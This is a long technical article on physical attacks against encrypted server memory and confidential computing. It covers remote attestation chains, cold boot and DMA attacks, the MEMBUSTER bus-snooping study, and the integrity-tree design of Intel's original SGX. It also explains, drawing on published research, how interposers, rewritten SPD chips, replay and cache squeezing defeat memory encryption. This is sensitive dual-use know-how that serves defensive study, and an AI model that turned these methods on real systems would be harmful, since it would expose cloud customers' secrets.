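# Physical attacks on encrypted server memory: tampered memory modules and bus interposers

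## Trusted execution environments, server memory and remote attestation

Physical attacks on encrypted server memory target a server's memory modules, or the wires between those modules and the processor, to defeat confidential computing. Confidential computing is a family of processor features from Intel, AMD and other chip makers. These features are meant to guarantee that when a customer rents a computer in someone else's data center, the customer's data stays secret and nobody can alter it unnoticed, even if the company running the computer is hostile. Between December 2024 and September 2026, researchers published five attacks that break this guarantee, using parts that cost from about $10 to just under $1,000.

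Without a trusted execution environment, the customer depends on the provider's good conduct. A cloud provider normally rents out virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but share one physical server. The hypervisor, the host software that runs them, can read and write all of their memory. Providers guard against abuse with background checks, access audits and network segmentation. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical primer on AMD's system, that these controls are administrative and don't change the architecture, so anyone with enough privilege on the host can still copy a customer's memory and extract the keys from it.

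A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. In their slides for *BadRAM*, the earliest of the five attacks, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) summarize the selling point as "TEEs lock out the cloud provider". An enclave is a TEE that protects one part of an application. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, so the customer can run an existing operating system and its programs there.

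Three products matter here:

- Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) provides enclaves.
- Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which arrived with the 4th Generation Xeon server processors, provides CVMs. Intel-signed software, the TDX module, stands between each CVM and the hypervisor.
- AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) also provides CVMs. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, generates their encryption keys and controls how they start.

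In all three, the hypervisor or operating system still decides when the protected code runs, supplies its physical memory and carries its network and disk traffic. It can also shut the protected code down, and neither vendor promises to prevent that. A TEE does not fix bugs in the customer's own software. Both vendors also exclude attacks that use hardware on the memory bus from their security guarantees.

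### How a processor reaches its memory

Data is unencrypted inside the processor package and encrypted in the memory modules outside it. All five attacks work at that boundary, so following a single read across it helps explain them.

A program refers to its data by virtual addresses. The processor translates each one into a physical address, which identifies a location in the server's memory. A virtual machine needs two translations: the guest operating system's tables give an address that the guest treats as physical, and a second set of tables converts that into the real physical address. The processor then looks in its caches, the small fast memories on the chip. If the data is there, no request leaves the processor package. Lee, Jung and colleagues stress in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, an earlier study of bus snooping, that this makes the attack harder,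 because a request appears on the memory bus only when the last-level cache misses.

After a cache miss, the request goes to the memory controller, a circuit on the processor die. The controller maps the physical address to a location on a particular DIMM (a removable memory module). It sends the read command and location over wires called the command and address lines, and the module returns the data over separate data lines. For a write, the controller sends the data along with the command and location.

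With a TEE active, the memory controller also encrypts the data it writes to memory and decrypts the data it reads back. The command and address lines stay unencrypted because an ordinary module has to decode them to find the right cells. An interposer is a circuit board that sits between the processor and a DIMM and observes or alters the signals between them. It can record every location the processor accesses on that module, in order, along with the ciphertext stored there. If it can also change signals, it can redirect or block a write without the encryption key.

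One interposer doesn't capture all of a server's memory traffic. Intel requires at least eight DIMMs to activate SGX or TDX, which means 16 separate channels with DDR5, the current generation of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked DDR5 with equipment that could observe only one of these channels. They had to work out how Intel's processors assign physical addresses to modules, then modify the operating system so that the data they wanted landed on the channel they were watching. A bus attacker therefore usually needs control of the host software as well as physical access, and a hostile operator has both.

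Each DIMM carries a small serial presence detect (SPD) chip that stores the module's size and timings. At startup, the server's firmware, the BIOS, reads this chip and sets up the memory controller to match. If the stored size is twice the true size, the controller will send out addresses for cells that don't exist, and two physical addresses can end up at the same cell, which is called memory aliasing. Rewriting the chip normally takes physical access, but Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) notes that some manufacturers deliberately leave it unlocked to support colored lighting on gaming memory. On those modules, software with administrator rights can rewrite the chip.

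### How a distant customer checks the machine

Memory encryption is of little use to a customer who can't tell whether it is on. The operator could run the workload unencrypted and claim it was encrypted, or alter the code before loading it. Remote attestation is meant to let a remote party detect this, using a signed report of what code is running and on what kind of chip. The relying party is whoever checks the report and then trusts the machine with data or keys. That may be the customer who rented the machine or someone else, such as a user of the customer's service.

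The central item in the report is the launch measurement, a cryptographic hash of what the CVM contained when it started. On SEV-SNP the AMD Secure Processor computes it page by page. Writing *d* for the running value and H for the hash function SHA-384, each new page gives

*d*(new) = H( *d*(old), H(page contents), guest address, page type, permissions ).

Each step takes in the result of the previous one, so changing one byte in any fully measured page changes the final value. Loading the same pages in a different order or at different addresses also changes it. In a typical setup that boots Linux directly, the measurement includes the virtual firmware, the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line, but not programs that the CVM loads from disk later.

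In TDX, by contrast, the build-time measurement covers the virtual firmware, and four further registers record what loads afterward, using values the CVM itself supplies. In either design, the hash identifies the code but does not show whether the code is any good. To use the hash, the relying party needs to know the right value in advance, which requires a build process that produces the same bytes every time.

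#### Intel's chain of signatures

Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023), in *Intel TDX Demystified*, lay out the sequence for a TDX machine:

1. The relying party sends the CVM a random number, so that an old report can't pass for a new one.
2. The CVM asks the TDX module for a report and includes the random number. The processor fills in the measurements and adds an authentication code, made with a key that only the processor has. At this stage nobody off the machine can check the report.
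3. The CVM passes the report to the Quoting Enclave, an SGX enclave that Intel supplies and that runs on the host. The Quoting Enclave has the processor check the authentication code, then signs the report with its attestation key. The signed version is a "quote", and anyone can check it.
4. The relying party verifies the signature, looks for its random number and compares the measurements with the values it expects.

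Step 4 assumes that the attestation key belongs to a real Quoting Enclave, but the Quoting Enclave creates that key itself, so the relying party needs other evidence of where the key came from. A second Intel enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE), confirms that the Quoting Enclave on its machine is genuine and signs the public half of the attestation key with a machine-specific Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). When the operator registers the platform, Intel checks signatures made with keys from inside the processor and, if the checks pass, issues a certificate for the PCK. The relying party can then trace the quote to the attestation key, the attestation key to the PCK, and the PCK to Intel.

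The relying party also checks whether Intel has revoked any key in the chain and whether the platform is up to date. The second check compares the version numbers of the machine's security-relevant components, such as its firmware, with the versions Intel currently considers sound. A machine that lacks a security patch gets a worse status, and a careful relying party will refuse it. The check does not detect what is plugged into the memory slots, and the machines from which Chuang and colleagues extracted keys had the fully trusted "UpToDate" status.

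#### AMD's chain of signatures

AMD's version has fewer parts. The CVM sends its request to the AMD Secure Processor over an encrypted channel that the hypervisor can't read. The Secure Processor writes the report and signs it, normally with AMD's attestation key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). It derives the VCEK from the firmware versions on the machine and secrets fused into the chip at the factory. An AMD key for that processor family certifies the VCEK, and AMD's root key certifies the family key. The relying party downloads these certificates from AMD but should keep its own copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could otherwise substitute a fake.

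The VCEK depends on the firmware versions, so a firmware update produces a new key that can't be derived from the old one. AMD's counterpart to Intel's status check is a minimum firmware version that the relying party sets.

Both systems can also identify the processor that signed. An AMD report can carry a unique chip ID, although AMD offers cloud providers an alternative key whose certificates omit the chip ID. Intel's quotes contain a comparable number. Neither identifier shows where the processor is. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe this as a gap between what an attestation proves and what its users need to verify, since a chip in a guarded data center and the same model on a hobbyist's bench can both produce valid reports.

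A successful check usually triggers an action that can't be undone. In one common arrangement, the customer's CVM starts with an encrypted disk, and the customer's own server releases the disk key once the attestation passes. In another, the CVM generates a key for encrypted network connections and puts a hash of it in the report, so the other side knows the connection ends inside the TEE. Someone who can forge the report can get the disk key in the first case and pose as the CVM in the second.

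### Which secrets sit in ordinary memory

How a memory attack leads to a forged report depends on where each design keeps its secrets, and here Intel and AMD differ.

Intel's Quoting Enclave and PCE are software that runs on the same cores as everything else and keeps its working data, encrypted, in the same DIMMs. The PCE derives the PCK from root secrets that stay inside the processor, but enclave code computes with the PCK itself, and traces of that computation can reach the memory bus as ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues forced this traffic out of the caches and recovered the PCK from it, which was possible because Intel's encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. They could then sign their own attestation keys without an Intel Quoting Enclave. Because SGX and TDX both depend on the PCE, the same key let them forge reports for either.

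TDX keeps other sensitive items in the DIMMs too. Each CVM has a control structure there, encrypted under that CVM's own key, which holds the launch measurement and the debug-mode flag. In debug mode, the hypervisor may read the CVM's memory through an official interface. The tables that translate a CVM's private addresses are also in encrypted memory. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) attacked these structures in *DDRop*. They changed the measurement that Intel's own software then signed, without touching the signing keys.

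AMD's signing key is harder to attack from the memory bus because it belongs to the Secure Processor, not to software on the main cores. However, AMD does keep management data in the DIMMs. Each CVM has a guest context page that holds its launch measurement, its policy (including whether debug mode is allowed) and its memory encryption key. The Secure Processor encrypts this page. A second structure, the Reverse Map Table, records which CVM owns each page of physical memory. The processor checks this table to block forbidden writes, including writes to the guest context page. The table takes 16 bytes for every 4 KB of memory, or 4 GB on a server with 1 TB, which is too much to store on the chip.

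An attacker who gets around the table can tamper with the guest context page. *RMPocalypse*, a software attack on SEV-SNP from ETH Zurich, could enable debug mode and bypass attestation with a 100% success rate once the table's checks were disabled. Asad and colleagues cite another software-only attack, which extracted the secret behind AMD's signing key from an older generation of its server chips.

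CVMs on all of these systems keep the customer's secrets in the DIMMs, so a memory attack can target those secrets directly, without breaking attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a CVM on one of AMD's recent Zen 5 processors.

### The five attacks

A passive attack only observes memory traffic, while an active one changes either the SPD data that the BIOS reads at startup or the signals on the bus while the server runs. BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop are active attacks from overlapping teams around KU Leuven in Belgium. The two passive attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, come from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University.

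DDR4 and DDR5 modules need different interposers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement describes WireTap and Battering RAM as specific to its 3rd Generation Xeon platforms, which use DDR4. TEE.fail and DDRop attack the newer DDR5 servers. Instead of an interposer, BadRAM uses a module whose SPD chip the attacker can rewrite.

The prices below are for parts, and some assume second-hand equipment. DDRop's $159 is the cost per unit in a batch of ten and leaves out development and assembly labor.

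| Attack | Published | Memory | Type | Parts cost | TEEs attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadRAM | December 2024 | DIMM with a rewritable SPD chip | Active | About $10 | SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Active | About $50 | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Passive | Under $1,000 | SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Passive | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
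| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Active | $159 | TDX, SEV-SNP |

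## Cold boot, DMA and early bus snooping attacks

Physical attacks on memory are older than confidential computing. A cold boot attack reads the memory modules just after the power goes off. A DMA attack uses a plugged-in device to read memory while the computer runs, and bus snooping records the signals between the processor and its memory. Chip makers developed defenses against all three, and today's servers still have them.

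### Cold boot attacks

A DIMM contains DRAM, in which each cell is a capacitor that stores one bit as the presence or absence of charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller has to refresh every cell every few milliseconds. Manufacturers choose this interval so that practically no cell ever fails in normal use, and most cells hold their charge thousands of times longer. Because the interval is so short, most security experts used to assume that memory went blank almost as soon as the power failed.

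In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues measured how long memory keeps its contents without power. They filled the memory of six computers made between 1999 and 2007 with a known pattern, cut the power, and counted the wrong bits after restoring it. At normal operating temperature, the fastest-decaying memory lost everything in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took 35 seconds on average. Newer memory tended to decay faster.

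Cold slows the leakage. The team cooled the chips to about −50 °C with liquid sprayed from an ordinary "canned air" duster held upside down. The table gives the longest interval they reported for each of the four machines they cooled. An error rate of 50% means total loss, since random guessing would also get half the bits right.

| Memory type and year of computer | Time without power | Wrong bits at operating temperature | Wrong bits at −50 °C |
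| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDRAM, 1999 | 5 minutes | 50% | 0.000095% |
| DDR, 2001 | 10 minutes | 50% | 0.000036% |
| DDR, 2003 | 6 minutes | 42% | 0.00144% |
| DDR2, 2006 | 80 seconds | 50% | 0.18% |

One module spent an hour in liquid nitrogen and came back with 0.17% of its bits wrong.

That leaves plenty of time to copy the contents. In the simplest attack, the attacker restarts the machine into a very small program that saves the memory to a USB drive or sends it over a network cable. Briefly cutting the power instead of restarting normally gives the operating system no chance to wipe its secrets. If the machine's firmware clears memory at startup, the attacker can move the cooled modules to another computer. Servers with error-correcting memory usually clear it at startup, but Halderman and colleagues point out that a machine without error correction can read the same modules.

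The most valuable data in memory was usually a disk encryption key, which has to stay there while the disk is in use. Attackers had to find the key and repair any decayed bits, because a key with even one wrong bit is useless. If a 256-bit key has equal numbers of ones and zeros and 10% of the ones have decayed to zeros, trying every key that close to the damaged one means searching more than 2^56 candidates.

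The researchers avoided that search by using data that encryption programs store next to the key. AES, the standard cipher, expands a 128-bit key into 11 "round keys", 176 bytes in total, and programs keep them in memory to save time. Fixed rules derive all 176 bytes from the original key, so the expansion works like an error-correcting code. Nearly all cells in a given region also decay toward the same value, which makes recovery easier. With 15% of the vulnerable bits decayed, the team's program recovered the key in a fraction of a second. At 30%, it recovered about half of the keys within 30 seconds. A program can also use the rules to find the key, by scanning memory for any 176-byte block that nearly fits them.

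The team used these methods to get past BitLocker, FileVault and TrueCrypt, three widely used disk encryption products. They also recovered a user's login password from Mac OS X and private keys from Apache web servers. One common BitLocker setup, in which a security chip supplies the key at startup without asking for a password, was vulnerable even if the computer was off when stolen, because the thief could turn it on, let it load the key, and then attack the memory.

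#### From scrambling to encryption

Software offered only partial protection. A Linux kernel patch presented in 2011 kept the disk key in the processor's registers so that it never entered memory, but everything else in memory remained exposed.

Memory scramblers looked more promising, but they were not encryption. Intel's memory controllers began combining data with a pseudorandom stream before sending it to the module, flipping bits wherever the stream had a one. This was meant to break up long runs of identical bits, which cause interference and sudden swings in current, but it also made a copied memory image look like noise. However, the streams were short and repeated across memory, and blocks of zeros, which are very common, came out as the stream itself. German researchers showed in 2016 that 128 bytes of known data were enough to unscramble an entire DDR3 image. A University of Michigan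 group broke the DDR4 version the following year and argued that chip makers should replace scrambling with a real cipher.

With full memory encryption, the processor generates a random key at each boot and keeps it on the chip, so a module taken in a cold boot attack holds only ciphertext, and the key is lost when the power goes off. AMD's memory encryption first appeared in its Epyc server processors in 2017, according to HWCooling's *AMD Re-Enables RAM Encryption on Ryzen CPUs Following Criticism*, and Intel offers a counterpart on servers and business PCs.

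A cold boot attacker takes a single snapshot of memory and never writes anything back, so it doesn't matter if the encryption turns repeated data into repeated ciphertext or if the processor fails to detect altered contents. Both weaknesses matter a great deal when the attacker has access to the memory bus of a running server.

#### AMD's 2026 reversal on consumer chips

Most personal computers lack even this basic protection, and in 2026 some owners of AMD's Ryzen desktop chips discovered that they had lost it. AMD's Transparent Secure Memory Encryption (TSME) encrypts all memory without involving the operating system. AMD sold it as a feature of its Pro and Epyc lines, but it had also worked for years on some ordinary Ryzen chips. *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* (Constantin, 2026) lists cold boot attacks, snooping on the memory interface and removal of the modules among the attacks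 TSME blocks.

In April 2026 Ben Kilpatrick, a Linux hobbyist, ran a security checker on a Ryzen 7 9700X and found that it no longer supported memory encryption (TSME), although the BIOS setting was still on. TechSpot reports that Kilpatrick persuaded the motherboard maker MSI to investigate. MSI's engineers traced the change to AGESA 1.2.7.0, a version of the AMD startup code that board makers build into their BIOS. They tested two chips in the same board with the same settings, and TSME ran on the Pro chip but not on the consumer one. Kilpatrick asked AMD's engineers whether the limit was in the silicon or a policy in the firmware. One replied that he had no more information to share, and AMD's press office said that TSME was only for Pro processors.

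HWCooling thought the criticism of AMD was overdone. It noted that AMD had never advertised TSME on ordinary Ryzen chips and may never have tested it there, and that encryption slows memory access. It also called cold boot attacks on home computers "an extremely theoretical threat". Tom's Hardware's *AMD silently removes memory encryption from consumer Ryzen CPUs* was much more critical of the removal but also found no clear sign that AMD had advertised the feature. It did find that an AMD engineer had written in 2020 that a consumer Ryzen chip "should support TSME".

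AMD also removed TSME silently, which is harder to defend. The BIOS still showed it as enabled, and Windows users had no way to detect the change. Anyone relying on TSME to protect an encrypted disk was unknowingly exposed again to the kind of attack that Halderman and colleagues carried out in 2008.

AMD soon backed down. On June 19, *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs* (Roach, 2026) reported that the option would return in a July BIOS update. In its statement, AMD credited "valuable community feedback" and gave no reason for the removal (reproduced in Hellstrom, 2026, *AMD Seems To Have Silently Cut TSME Memory Encryption From Consumer Chips*). By June 25, ASUS had beta versions with TSME restored (Uko, 2026, *ASUS beta BIOS updates restore Ryzen 9000 memory encryption*), but final releases from board makers were still pending.

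### DMA attacks

TSME-style memory encryption does not protect against a device that reads memory through the memory controller. Direct memory access (DMA) makes computers much faster by letting disks, network cards and graphics cards read and write memory without passing each byte through the processor's cores. But a malicious device can also use DMA to request the contents of any physical address, and the controller will decrypt and return them.

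DMA attacks became practical once computers had external ports that supported DMA. FireWire, a connector for cameras and external drives, let an attached device read and write the host's memory directly. Maximillian Dornseif demonstrated the attack in 2004 with an iPod, and other researchers later used FireWire to get past the Windows login screen by changing the password check in memory. Halderman and colleagues cite DMA over FireWire, PCI and PC Card as an existing way to copy a running computer's memory. They considered their own method stronger because it needed no special hardware and the operating system could do little to stop it.

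Thunderbolt, which replaced FireWire on many computers, extends the internal PCI Express bus to an external socket, so it raised the same problem at higher speed.

The defense is the input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), which translates addresses for devices, much as address translation works for programs. The operating system gives each device a table of the memory pages it may use. When the device requests an address, the IOMMU looks it up in that table and blocks the request if there is no entry. Ideally, a network card can then reach only the buffers for its own packets.

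How well this works depends on the operating system. Some systems left the IOMMU off by default for years. Even when it is on, it usually can't grant access to anything smaller than a 4 KB page, so a device allowed to read a small buffer can also read everything else on that page. In 2019 the Thunderclap project, led from the University of Cambridge, built a fake network card that exploited such gaps on several operating systems. A year later Björn Ruytenberg showed that, on many Thunderbolt laptops, an attacker left alone with the machine for a few minutes could rewrite the chip that stored the port's security settings, after which the port accepted any device. Machines whose operating system used the IOMMU to restrict Thunderbolt devices were much better protected.

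A confidential virtual machine can't rely on the IOMMU alone, because the hypervisor normally fills in the IOMMU's tables. In SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, the processor therefore prevents ordinary devices from reading protected memory unencrypted. An attacker who can't get the data through the memory controller is left with tapping the wiring between the controller and the DIMMs.

### Bus snooping before and after SGX

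Attackers tapped the wiring of small devices long before anyone did it to an enclave. The DS5002FP, a secure microcontroller for products such as payment terminals, kept its program encrypted in external memory. It encrypted one byte at a time, so each memory location had only 256 possible ciphertexts. In 1998 Markus Kuhn fed the chip bytes he had chosen and worked out from its reactions which ciphertexts stood for which instructions. He could then write a short program that made the chip output its decrypted memory.

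Microsoft hid the startup code for its first Xbox console inside one of the console's chips. In 2002 Andrew Huang, then a graduate student at MIT, tapped the link between that chip and a neighboring chip and read the code as it passed, including a decryption key. Microsoft had assumed that the link was too fast for a hobbyist to tap.

Later designs encrypted memory in larger blocks, and SGX's original encryption also detected tampering, but none of them hid the addresses. In 2020, Lee and colleagues, working with the memory manufacturer SK Hynix, used an attack they called MEMBUSTER to show how much the addresses alone could reveal.

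#### How MEMBUSTER read a document from its addresses

The target was a desktop computer with an Intel Core i5-8400 processor and a single 8 GB DDR4 module. An interposer under the module copied the command and address signals to an analyzer, which could record about 16 seconds at a time. The researchers worked out how the processor assigns physical addresses to locations in the module. They also modified the SGX driver, part of the untrusted operating system, to log which physical pages held which parts of the enclave. With both mappings, they could match each recorded signal to a position in the victim program's memory.

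One target was Hunspell, the spell checker in LibreOffice and Chrome. Hunspell splits its dictionary into many short lists and chooses a list by hashing the word. To check a word, it searches that list in order until it finds a match. The dictionary is public, so an attacker can compute in advance which addresses Hunspell will access for each word, then match the recorded addresses to words and recover the document's text.

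The other was Memcached, an in-memory database, which in this scenario indexed the words in a mail server's messages. The attacker first emails the victim a known word and sees which memory address the server looks up, which shows where the hash table starts. Later lookups reveal the hash of each word in the victim's own mail, and the attacker can turn most hashes back into words using a precomputed list.

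The main obstacle was the processor's 9 MB last-level cache, which kept many lookups off the bus. Turning the cache off would have slowed the enclave so much that the victim might notice. Lee and colleagues instead used a technique they call cache squeezing. Part of the physical address determines which section of the cache data can use. The operating system picks the physical pages, so a hostile OS can give the enclave pages that all compete for the same 1/32 of the cache. This squeezed up to 748 pages, nearly 3 MB, into about 288 KB. The pages kept pushing each other out, so far more lookups reached the bus.

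Squeezing raised the share of words recovered from 44% to 96% for a list of 10,000 random words, and from 34% to 82% for Memcached. *The Wizard of Oz* was harder to recover because it often repeats words, and a repeated word tends to still be in the cache. Squeezing alone recovered at most 21% of it. When the attackers also ran programs on other cores to fill the same part of the cache, they recovered 85%, or 95% not counting common words such as "the". Hunspell ran up to 36% slower. Memcached ran 8% faster because the modified driver never moved its pages out of the enclave's memory.

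The Hunspell figures somewhat overstate how well the attack would work in practice. The researchers replaced words missing from the dictionary with similar ones that were in it. They also scored the attack using whichever of several top-ranked reconstructions was closest to the true text, which a real attacker couldn't identify. Because they had limited access to the analyzer, they ran each configuration on the real hardware only once. Still, the attack clearly worked, and stronger data encryption would not have stopped it. Stopping it would require either that the victim program access memory in a pattern that doesn't depend on its secrets, which slows programs considerably, or that the DIMMs have circuits to decrypt addresses.

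#### Why the price was reassuring

Recording traffic on a memory bus takes fast, specialized equipment. The analyzer has to sample at least as fast as the memory's clock, which runs at 800 to 1,600 MHz for DDR4, and store what it captures. On a common 1,200 MHz module, the addresses alone amount to 4.47 GiB per second, and the data would add 17.88 GiB per second. Lee and colleagues gave a purchase price for only one analyzer, $170,000. They used SK Hynix's analyzer instead of buying one.

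At that price, bus attacks could easily seem to be only for governments and chip laboratories. The attacker needed expensive instruments, physical access, control of the operating system and detailed knowledge of the victim's program. MEMBUSTER recovered words from two programs whose memory accesses happened to reveal them, but it didn't decrypt anything or extract a signing key.

The same price survey listed two other analyzers that rented for $6,500 and $8,000 a month, which a criminal group or a dishonest data center operator could afford. Lee and colleagues called the cost manageable for a strongly motivated attacker. Commercial analyzers are also built for engineers who must record memory traffic at full speed for long stretches, whereas an attacker who controls the machine can slow the memory down and needs to record only the few moments when a secret crosses the bus. Within five years,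 WireTap had cut the cost of the equipment to under $1,000.

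## What server memory encryption protects and what it leaves out

An interposer is useful against today's servers because the signals it taps reveal information and can be changed unnoticed. Both weaknesses exist because Intel and AMD chose a kind of memory encryption that can cover terabytes but does little to detect tampering. Intel's first SGX processors checked for tampering far more thoroughly, but they protected only 96 MB of data.

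### Three guarantees

*Toleo* (Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy, 2024) divides memory protection into three guarantees. Confidentiality keeps the contents secret. Integrity means the processor detects when someone has altered the contents. Freshness means a read of an address returns the latest value written there.

Suppose a CVM runs a digital wallet that opens with a four-digit PIN and locks after three wrong guesses. It keeps the PIN in one memory location and the number of guesses left in another. What an attacker on the memory bus can do depends on which guarantee is missing:

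- Without confidentiality, the attacker reads the PIN.
- Without integrity, the attacker overwrites the number of guesses left with junk. The junk decrypts to a random number, most likely a huge one, and the wallet counts down from there.
- Without freshness, the attacker copies the encrypted number while it stands at three, makes two wrong guesses, and puts the copy back. Enough repetitions will get through all 10,000 PINs, and the attacker never has to decrypt anything.

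Putting old ciphertext back in memory is called replay, and the usual integrity check, a message authentication code (MAC), doesn't stop it. A MAC is a short tag that the processor computes from the data with a secret key and stores with the data. If an attacker writes junk to memory, the check fails because the attacker can't compute a matching tag. But Taassori, Shafiee and Balasubramonian point out in *VAULT* that an old block with its old tag passes, because the processor produced both.

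Replay attacks can do much worse than reset a counter. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes an attacker who loads a forged enclave and records its encrypted memory. The attacker then loads the genuine enclave and replaces its memory with the recording. Without replay protection, the processor would run the forged code while reporting the genuine enclave's identity.

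### How the original SGX provided all three

Gueron, who worked on SGX at Intel, describes in the paper the Memory Encryption Engine, the hardware that blocked such attacks in the first SGX processors, which were desktop and laptop chips. The engine protected a fixed region of memory, 128 MB by default. It worked in 64-byte lines, the unit in which a processor moves data to and from memory.

Each line has a 56-bit version counter that changes on every write. To encrypt a line, the engine runs its address and version through the AES cipher and combines the output with the data:

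*C* = *P* ⊕ E(address, version)

Here *P* is the plaintext, *C* is the ciphertext, and E is AES encryption with a secret key that the processor generates at startup. The symbol ⊕ is XOR, which flips a bit of one input wherever the other input has a 1. Writing 0, then 1, then 0 to the same address produces three unrelated ciphertexts, because the version changes with each write.

Data encrypted this way is easy to tamper with, since flipping one bit of *C* flips the same bit of *P*. The engine therefore also computes a 56-bit MAC from the ciphertext, address and version. It recomputes the MAC on every read, and if the result doesn't match, it discards the data and locks the memory controller. The machine then hangs until someone restarts it, and it restarts with new keys.

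An attacker gets one guess per restart, with a 1 in 2^56 chance of success. Gueron calculated that even with a restart every millisecond, a forgery would take about two million years on average.

#### A tree of counters

The chip has far too little room for all the version counters, so the engine stores them in ordinary memory, where an attacker could restore an old counter along with the old data and the old tag. To prevent this, the engine packs eight counters into each 64-byte line, together with a tag that depends on a counter one level up. It groups and tags those higher counters the same way, level by level, up to a root that never leaves the chip.

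If an attacker rolls back a data line, its tag and its version, the tag on the line of versions will no longer match, because the counter above it has since changed. Rolling back that counter too only moves the mismatch up a level, and the attacker can't reach the root.

A write changes a counter at every level, so the engine must recompute the tag at each level. It checks the old tags first because otherwise an attacker could roll back one counter just before a legitimate write to a neighboring counter on the same line, and the engine would compute a valid new tag over both counters.

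#### How deep the tree gets

With eight branches per node, each added level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory. A 128 MB region holds 2^27 / 2^6 = 2^21 64-byte lines. Since 2^21 = 8^7, a tree that narrows to a single counter needs seven levels. One terabyte holds 2^34 lines and needs twelve levels, because eleven can cover only 8^11 = 2^33 lines.

Each level can add a memory access every time the processor reads a line. Dong and colleagues put the maximum at seven extra accesses for 128 MB and 13 for the 28 TB that a rack of servers might share.

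Intel's engine shortened the tree by keeping 512 counters (4 KB) on the chip. These replaced the top three levels (8^3 = 512) and left four in memory. Protecting 1 TB the same way would take 32 MB of dedicated on-chip storage, because that storage has to grow in proportion to the memory it protects.

#### What it cost

Even with the shortcut, a fully checked read fetched six lines from memory: the data, its tag, its version and three higher counters. The engine had a small cache for versions and counters, and it could stop fetching higher counters as soon as it found one of these in the cache. If the version was cached, the read needed only two lines from memory, the data and its tag.

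Gueron measured the slowdown with a Go-playing program from a standard benchmark suite. Across ten input files, the slowdown averaged 5.5% and ranged from 2.2% to 14%. To isolate the engine's own effect, Gueron chose an enclave that fit entirely in the protected region, which made this a favorable case.

The storage overhead was higher. Each 64-byte line needed 8 bytes for its tag and 8 for its version, or 24 MB for 96 MB of data. The higher levels of the tree added less than 2 MB. Alignment gaps brought the total overhead to 32 MB of the 128 MB region.

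Programs that needed more than 96 MB slowed down the most because the operating system had to move pages in and out of the protected region. Each move took about 40,000 processor cycles, compared with about 200 to access data already inside. In simulations by Taassori and colleagues, programs ran 5.55 times slower on average than without protection. Extending Intel's tree to all of memory reduced the simulated slowdown to 1.71 times, but the tags and counters then took up 25% of memory, or 256 GB on a 1 TB server.

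### Why Intel dropped the tree

Cloud providers wanted SGX on servers with several processors and far more memory. Developers had also begun to put whole applications into enclaves, which Intel had expected to hold only small amounts of sensitive code and data. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that Intel considered shrinking the integrity tree or caching more of it, then removed it. The only remaining slowdown was a small encryption delay on each memory access.

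Johnson and colleagues acknowledged the trade-off in a table comparing the old and new designs. They concluded that both protected confidentiality, integrity and freshness against hostile software, but that the new design no longer protected integrity or freshness against hostile hardware. It still protected confidentiality, though they added in a footnote that the encryption works only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, "and not while the system is changing the data".

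Intel kept replay protection, along with encryption and integrity protection, for SGX traffic on the link between processors in a multi-processor server, which an attacker could tap. Replay protection adds much less overhead on a link than in memory, because the processors at both ends can keep a running count of messages. Memory can't keep such a count, so the processor would need a separate counter for every line of memory.

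The new version, usually called Scalable SGX, arrived with the 3rd Generation Xeon. The hardware gap looked expensive to exploit at the prices Lee and colleagues had found for bus analyzers. Dong and colleagues nevertheless call the loss of freshness "a significant security compromise".

### The same value always gives the same ciphertext

Scalable SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, four to a line, in essentially the same way:

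*C* = E(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

*T* is the "tweak", a value that the processor derives from the block's physical address. To decrypt, the processor computes *P* = D(*C* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*, where D is AES decryption. This construction is called XEX, for XOR-encrypt-XOR. Intel uses AES-XTS, the standardized form. Asad and colleagues report that AMD used AES-XEX with 128-bit keys in its third-generation Epyc processors and moved to AES-XTS with 256-bit keys in the fourth generation.

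The tweak makes the same data encrypt to different ciphertext at different addresses, so a page of zeros doesn't show up as a repeating pattern. It also stops an attacker from copying ciphertext from one address to another, because a block encrypted with one tweak decrypts to noise under another.

The tweaks have to stay secret. An attacker who knew *T*₁ and *T*₂, the tweaks of two addresses, could take a ciphertext from the first address, XOR it with *T*₁ ⊕ *T*₂, and store the result at the second. It would decrypt to *P* ⊕ *T*₁ ⊕ *T*₂, which the attacker could predict if they knew the original plaintext *P*. Intel computes the tweak by encrypting the address with a separate key. AMD explains in its guidance on ciphertext visibility that since its second-generation Epyc processors, the tweak has also included a random value generated at startup.

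Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. If a program writes 0, 1 and 0 to one address, the ciphertexts are

*a* = E(0 ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*, *b* = E(1 ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*, and then *a* again.

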